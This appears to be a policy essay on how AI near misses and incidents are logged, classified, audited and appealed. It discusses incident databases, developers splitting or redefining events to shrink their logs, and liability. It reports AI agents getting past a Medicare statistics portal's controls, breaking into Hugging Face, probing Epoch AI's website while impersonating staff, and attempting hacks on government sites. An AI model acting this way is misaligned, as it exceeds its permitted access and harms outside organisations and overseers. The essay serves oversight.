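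In 950 of the 1,901 cases, about half, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before or after the incident. In another 99, it disclosed the risk only afterwards. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors about the type of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

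These omissions may be legal, because companies have to tell investors only about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a harm to strangers may cost the company nothing. The figures fit this explanation. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that damaged things like public information or democratic processes. A developer may likewise overlook harm to outsiders when it judges its own near misses, which is a reason to put events that could harm only outsiders in the heavily sampled group.

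The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so the public databases depend very little on what companies choose to reveal, which makes them useful to an auditor. An auditor with access to a developer's log could also make a stricter comparison than Allmendinger and colleagues did, by looking for each incident in the log and not just its type.

Public databases are much less useful for near misses. Allmendinger and colleagues included only events that caused harm, and journalists seldom hear of an upload that a filter blocked. The auditor could check whether near misses are logged by triggering some as a test. If the auditor triggers 50 blocked actions without warning the staff who keep the log, and only 40 appear in it, the log is missing about a fifth of events like those.

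### Splitting events and changing definitions

A developer can also split one event into several that each fall below the reporting threshold, as in the earlier example of the 20 visa applications. The device rules are less vulnerable to this. The FDA wants a separate report for every event, but whether an event is reportable depends on what the malfunction could do if it happened again, and splitting the event doesn't change that.

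Splitting harmless events into multiple entries can also defeat an audit. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 events in the log are misjudged, and the developer records each of the other 1,980 as five entries. The log grows to 9,920 entries, and the chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one of the 20 falls from 78% to 26%. This requires no false entries, and a change in logging software could cause it by accident.

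The auditor can sample groups of related entries instead of single entries, and judge the combined risk of each group. Software can group entries that have the same model, task and target and occurred within, say, a week. The auditor should look at some of the groups by hand, because a group that is too broad could hide one dangerous action among hundreds of harmless ones.

Narrowing a definition is harder to notice. If a developer logs every action that an agent attempted outside its permissions, the log includes the blocked upload. If the developer changes "attempted" to "completed", the log omits the upload and every other event that a barrier stopped. The number of recorded near misses then falls sharply, and the developer can present this as an improvement in safety.

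Definitions of harm can narrow in the same way. The FDA's guidance cites a 2009 federal appeals court ruling on what counts as a serious injury, in a case involving TMJ Implants, a maker of jaw implants. The court accepted that some complications might seem clinically insignificant, but agreed that they were serious when they required interventions such as antibiotics or further surgery. A company that judged complications without considering the treatment they required would have reported fewer injuries.

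The results of Allmendinger and colleagues also depend on how broadly they define a match. If they use seven broad categories of risk instead of 24 types, the share of incidents that companies never disclosed falls from 50% to 42%. If they count a filing that mentions any AI harm as disclosure, the share falls to 26%.

An auditor should write its own definition of a loggable event, apply it to a sample of the agents' raw records and compare the result with the developer's log. When a developer changes its definition, the developer should classify events under both versions for a few months. If the old definition produces 400 events and the new one 90, the regulator can see that the change removed 310 events from the count, and can ask to read some of them.

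## Letting outsiders challenge a classification

An auditor can sample a developer's log only if the developer or the law allows it. Most people with a reason to dispute a classification never see the log, so they have to rely on news reports, records from their own servers and whatever an agent left behind on the public internet.

### Classifying events from news reports

The AI Incident Database is the best-known attempt to classify AI failures from public evidence alone. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide how to record it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) separates incidents, which involve alleged harm or near harm, from issues, which are dangers that haven't yet led to an event or that nobody has detected. In a near harm, a chain of events could readily have caused harm, but something outside the AI system prevented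 it. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

Under this rule, the blocked upload of customer files might not count. An editor would have to decide whether the company's network filter was part of the AI system, and editors could reasonably disagree. The rule keeps the archive to a manageable size, but it leaves out many of the near misses that a reporting law would most need to cover.

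Other catalogues classify events differently. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor classifies an event as an incident if it led to harm and as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. A collision avoided by inches and a warning about a weakness that nobody has exploited can therefore both be labelled hazards. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent register, is broader still. It includes public disputes about a system even if the system has hurt no one.

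Editors at the AI Incident Database judge, for every event they accept, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They rely on published sources, and Atherton and McGregor stress that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

The editors show uncertainty mainly through wording. They use "allegedly" or "reportedly" in a title while a claim rests on a lawsuit or a news story, and drop the qualifier once a court or regulator has made a formal finding. If the parties settle without an admission, the editors still describe the wrongdoing as "alleged". Several reports can support one incident record, so a company's denial can appear beside the complaint it answers. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the record.

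### What automated sorting does to the numbers

The OECD monitor uses software to collect and sort news articles, which makes it large but repetitive. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* looked for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

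Their search of the AI Incident Database had a different flaw. A language model estimated how many instances of harm each record described, and its total rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two records about the problem in general, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

Severity ratings are also uncertain. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a Claude model to rate each incident in the database on ten kinds of harm. Preliminary spot checks, which were not a formal study of agreement, suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. The model rates severity from a structured list of the reported harms because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes. The tool also stores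 a short reason for every decision, so anyone who disagrees has something specific to dispute.

The classification framework, published in 2026, is meant to make such data more useful by narrowing the question. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the danger, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, because a rising count may only reflect more people using the technology.

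For chatbots and self-harm, the researchers estimated that there were 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million (60%) of the 2024 conversations and 4 million (33%) of the 2025 ones. After allowing for errors in the estimates, the researchers gave a 59% chance that use was growing while each conversation became safer, a 10% chance that both use and the harm per conversation were growing, and a 32% chance that the data could not establish the trend.

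Much of this result depends on ChatGPT figures that OpenAI chose to publish and that the researchers applied to other companies' chatbots. Even when outsiders ask a better question than the company does, they may still need the company's data to answer it.

The framework also lets an analyst decline to answer. If the plausible range for a quantity runs from, say, 100 to more than 10,000, the analyst records that the evidence can't support an estimate. The researchers reached no classification for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported. Near misses have the same problem. Public databases can show that a kind of harm has occurred and sometimes whether it is becoming more common, but they seldom show how close a particular blocked action came to causing harm.

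### Why companies rarely contribute

Companies could fill many of these gaps. Sean McGregor, who began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years this has not happened as he had hoped, mainly because of legal liability. A list of harms that a company's products have caused "may produce records subject to legal discovery", the process by which the other side in a lawsuit obtains internal documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. After that verdict, a company lawyer would probably not encourage engineers to write candid accounts of their chatbots' near misses.

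Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without describing them as harm. An auditor should ask for these records by type, because a request for "incidents" may turn up very little.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liabilities. That may help engineers fix problems, but it could make classifications harder to challenge, because American courts often treat confidential legal advice as privileged. Someone suing the company could still get the facts in a log through discovery, but might not get a lawyer's memo on whether the event was serious.

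McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, since officials already know how to collect data on software flaws and companies object less. This seems politically realistic, but it would leave out events such as the false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a much wider range of terms, from vulnerabilities to hazards, and set out a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the definitions and thresholds.

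### Who could object, and what they know

| Challenger | What they can often establish | What they usually can't | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person or organisation | What reached their systems and what they stood to lose | What the agent would have done next | Little to fear, but they may never hear of the event |
| Employee of the developer | What the logs contain and who disagreed internally | How much outsiders would have suffered | Whistleblower laws, for some staff and some risks |
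| Outside researcher | Public traces and patterns across many sites | Which model was involved and who ran it | Mostly promises from companies |
| Another developer | Whether its own agents behave the same way | What the first developer's logs contain | Its own lawyers |

The people an agent nearly harmed have the strongest claim to be heard, but they can't object to a classification they don't know about. An OpenAI agent got past controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public data. *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Medicare Statistics Portal* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that nobody told officials for nearly three months. An appeal deadline counted from the day of the breach could have expired before Australia knew about it. Information Age later reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely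 unacceptable". The Australian government evidently cared about more than the damage, which alone would have placed the breach near the bottom of a severity scale.

Employees may know that a colleague argued for a higher grade and lost. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report breaches of the act and activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them each month on what the company has done about their report. An engineer whose only complaint is that a near miss deserved a higher grade may not qualify, because a wrong grade need not break the law and most near misses are far from catastrophic. The protection should extend to anyone who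 disputes a classification in good faith, whatever their job and however small the event.

Outside researchers have found incidents that no company had disclosed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites where agents had gathered, well beyond the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used. But traces on the internet seldom identify who was responsible. *Incident Investigations*, an index from the non-profit research group Transluce, listed five investigations by mid-October 2026, two of which give the model and operator as unknown.

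*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same group, shows how much researchers can learn about a near miss without access to logs. The researchers used records from a website-scanning service and a Portuguese web archive. Agents had used both to send requests to other sites. The records showed two crude hacking attempts, one against a civil rights database at the US Department of Education and the other against Library and Archives Canada. Both failed, and the researchers found no case in their data of agents reaching non-public information.

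Cable and colleagues could therefore establish that agents made the attempts and that none succeeded within their data. To judge whether the attempts were near misses, someone would also need to know how close they came to succeeding, which the websites' owners could test. They would also need to know whether the agents gave up or somebody stopped them, which only the operator's records would show.

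Researchers can do much more with access, as the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research while its own inquiry was still under way, which Redwood welcomed. But OpenAI gave this access voluntarily, and a researcher who has just embarrassed a company can't count on getting it.

Researchers who test systems themselves also face legal risk. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to do either if the researcher follows rules on responsible disclosure. This would give researchers some protection, but the company being tested could withdraw its promise more easily than a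 government could repeal a law.

Other developers can rerun a similar task on their own models, and may know that an attempt that failed in another company's test succeeded in their own. They also gain if a regulator criticises a competitor, so the regulator should accept their evidence but decide for itself whether to reopen the case.

### Three events on Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that took place while Trajectory Labs was running the agents in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Epoch reported that the agents accessed no private data.

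Neither organisation could classify these events well alone, because each would normally hold different evidence.

| Claim | Epoch AI, which owns the website | Trajectory Labs, which ran the agents |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The requests and messages that reached it | The agents' instructions, reasoning and full list of actions |
| What would have happened otherwise | Whether the weaknesses that the agents looked for existed | How often the agents would have kept trying, which it could measure with reruns |
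| How bad it would have been | What private data the website could have exposed | Very little |

If Epoch's records showed 40 requests that tested for a flaw the website doesn't have, Epoch could reasonably call them harmless. The requests would look more worrying if Trajectory Labs' transcripts showed that the agents had a list of other flaws to try and ran out of time. The transcripts could also show that the agents decided to stop before sending anything dangerous, which would make the requests less worrying.

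The AI Incident Database's rule for attempted exploits also requires both kinds of evidence. A failed attempt can count as a near harm if a real target faced a credible chain of events leading to harm, and a failed step, an outside intervention or some independent circumstance broke the chain. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to count every blocked probe as a near harm. Epoch was a real target, so the classification depends on whether the chain was credible. The agents accessed no private data, but this doesn't settle whether the chain was credible, because the same is true of every near miss of this kind.

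Epoch isn't a neutral judge either. A website owner has a reason to reassure its users that its defences worked, just as an evaluator has a reason to present its agents' behaviour as limited. If both publish accounts, readers can at least look for requests that appear in only one. The company that trained the model may have more evidence, for example that the model has impersonated people in other tests.

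UK AISI involved the affected party more directly after its own hacking exercise, in which a model used GitHub, a platform for software developers. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the model's actions had broken its terms of service. The two organisations then removed what the model had left behind and told the users it had contacted. They were right to clean up, but doing so can destroy evidence that an outside researcher would need. An evaluator should give a third party a complete copy of that evidence before deleting anything.

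### How software security handles disputed scores

People who find flaws in software have argued with the companies that make it for decades, and they have public procedures for doing so. A flaw normally gets an identifier in a shared catalogue, CVE. It may also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". The score is a judgement about what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone has tried, so it resembles a judgement about a near miss.

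A few of the analyst's decisions determine most of the score. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a program, without the victim doing anything, scores 9.8. If the analyst decides that the attacker must already have access to the victim's computer, the score is 8.4. If the victim must also open a file, it is 7.8. Two analysts who agree on how the code works can therefore disagree on whether the flaw is critical.

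People who rate the severity of software flaws often disagree, even when they use the same scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In 2023 the security company VulnCheck counted about 25,000 flaws that had two CVSS scores, one from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and one from another source, usually the vendor. The two scores conflicted in about 14,000 cases. Wunder and colleagues, in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), had 196 regular CVSS users score common types of flaw and found that they applied several of the criteria inconsistently. When 59 people later scored the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. CVSS has detailed definitions and has been used for years, so a new scale for AI near misses is unlikely to be applied more consistently at first.

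In 2023 the government database gave a score of 9.8 to an old bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, objected publicly that at worst the bug made the program retry a failed transfer sooner than the user had asked. The database cut the score to 3.3. The first analyst had apparently assumed the worst about a type of bug that can be dangerous, while Stenberg knew what this one did. Developers of AI systems will sometimes be right for the same reason, so they should be able to appeal too.

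The catalogue also marked the curl entry "disputed". It uses this mark when someone credibly denies that an entry describes a real vulnerability, and it takes no side. Anyone who still objects can appeal to the organisation that supervises the one that issued the identifier. AI incident databases could easily adopt the mark and link to both accounts. The mark works less well for a reporting threshold, because somebody still has to decide whether the developer must file a report. A developer could also dispute every entry about its products, so the mark should require a stated reason and some evidence.

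Published scores are useful even when they conflict, because a customer who sees 9.8 from the government and 5.0 from the vendor knows there is something to investigate. Under current AI reporting laws, the public usually sees no score.

### California's lawsuit

A court can overrule both a developer and a regulator. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

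Foreseeability concerns what a company should have expected before an event, while a near-miss judgement concerns what would have followed if the event had gone differently. California could win by showing that OpenAI should have expected its agents to attack an outside company, without proving that the break-in nearly became a catastrophe. OpenAI could win if nobody could reasonably have predicted the break-in, even if one more failed safeguard would have made it far worse.

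The company's earlier records are relevant to both questions, because previous near misses are among the best evidence that a company had warning. Most of the 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October date from May or June, before the July break-in. If staff had noticed and understood some of those cases by July, the state's argument is stronger. If they found them only by searching old logs afterwards, OpenAI can argue that it didn't know, although the state could reply that it should have looked.

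Courts can compel a company to produce documents and its employees to testify under oath, and the judge has no stake in how a near miss is classified. But courts are poorly suited to routine classification. A case can take years, and many settle without deciding the facts. A private person also normally needs to have suffered some harm to claim damages, which rules out most near misses. A state can sometimes seek penalties or an order to change a practice without an injured victim, but no attorney general will sue over hundreds of blocked uploads a year.

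### Liability and candour

If earlier near misses can prove that a company had warning, the company has a reason to call them harmless or not record them. This is the most specific form of McGregor's concern. He wants AI to adopt aviation's blameless approach, which treats the first failure of a kind as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish.

Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain missing records, however. Medical device manufacturers also face product liability claims, but federal rules require them to keep files on the events they decide not to report, and they do. A legal duty can make companies keep records even when their lawyers would prefer they didn't. Those records may not be frank, though, because lawyers can remove the opinions from them.

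Some American laws encourage frankness without hiding the facts. Under a 2005 patient safety law, much of the analysis that hospitals send to approved safety organisations stays out of lawsuits, but the patient's original medical record remains available. Litigants also can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can gather the same facts themselves.

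A safe harbour for AI near misses could follow this pattern. Courts could still examine the logs, the model's actions and the state of each barrier. The developer's estimate of what would have happened, and any later verdict on appeal, would not count as an admission in a damages case about that event. An engineer could then write "30% chance of a leak" without giving the other side's lawyers an admission to use in that case.

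The hard case is a later accident. Suppose the engineer writes 30%, the company does nothing, and six months later the same kind of agent publishes another customer's files. Keeping the safe harbour would deny the victims their best evidence that the company had warning, but removing it would make engineers hesitate to write down such estimates. The victims' claim seems stronger, so the protection should end for harm of the same kind that occurs after the company has had a reasonable time to fix the problem, perhaps 90 days. Companies would then have some reason to lower their estimates, but also a reason to fix problems quickly, because doing so would keep the protection useful.

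A developer should lose the protection entirely if it conceals an event, alters a log or punishes an employee who disagrees. Regulators should also be free to use the estimate to order repairs, since the safe harbour is meant to limit damages claims, not safety measures.

### A minimum appeal procedure

No AI reporting law gives outsiders a right to have a classification reviewed. A workable review process could be fairly small. The time periods below are suggestions.

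Anyone the event harmed or nearly harmed should have the right to appeal its classification, as should current and former employees of the developer and researchers who have evidence of the event. The developer could appeal a verdict that an event is reportable, but its report would stay on file during the appeal. Rivals and members of the public could send evidence to the regulator, which could open an appeal itself. A challenger would have to identify the event and a specific error in the classification, such as relying on a backup filter that was switched off, rather than just say that the event seems serious.

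Outsiders can hardly use these rights if the classification is secret. When a developer finds that its agent entered or tried to enter an outside organisation's systems, it should tell that organisation, normally within 72 hours, and state how it has classified the event. The regulator could publish short anonymised entries for events with no identifiable outside target.

Challengers, such as website owners, should submit the evidence they have, but they should not have to prove what happened inside a developer's systems. Once a challenge passes a basic check, the developer must preserve the logs and the model and give the appeal panel access to both. The panel would see trade secrets and personal data, but the challenger would not. The panel could also order reruns and choose the assumptions. If the developer no longer has records it had a duty to keep, the event should count as reportable.

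Outsiders should have 60 days to file a challenge, starting when they are notified of the classification or, if nobody told them, when they could reasonably have learned of it. Challenges should also have a final deadline of, say, two years after the event, and developers would have to keep the relevant records until then. The panel should normally decide within 60 days and could move faster if the same agent is still in use.

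The appeal panel should come from a different office and include nobody who took part in the first decision. American nuclear operators can appeal only to the regulator's own staff, which is quick but leaves the agency checking its own work. Panel members should record their estimates before they see the original verdict. They should judge the whole case again, since an appeal limited to procedural mistakes would leave a careful but wrong estimate in place. The panel also needs the power to look for events that never reached the first judges, as the second review of the RECORD trial shows.

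Each appeal can have more readers than an initial classification because there are fewer appeals. If challengers appeal 5% of 500 classifications a year and ten people each spend three hours on every appeal, the reading takes 750 hours, less than half of what one full-time specialist works in a year. Reruns and staff time would add to that.

The panel should publish its range, its reasons and any dissent. It should also publish the exact counterfactual question it answered and the assumption that would change the verdict if it were wrong, so that later challengers know what new evidence to look for.

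The regulator should publish how many appeals succeed, separately for developers and outsiders. People tend to appeal the most doubtful classifications, so a reversal rate of 40% would not mean that 40% of all classifications are wrong. But if outsiders bring 50 appeals over several years and never win, either developers are classifying events very well or the panel is deferring to them. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed cases could help show which.
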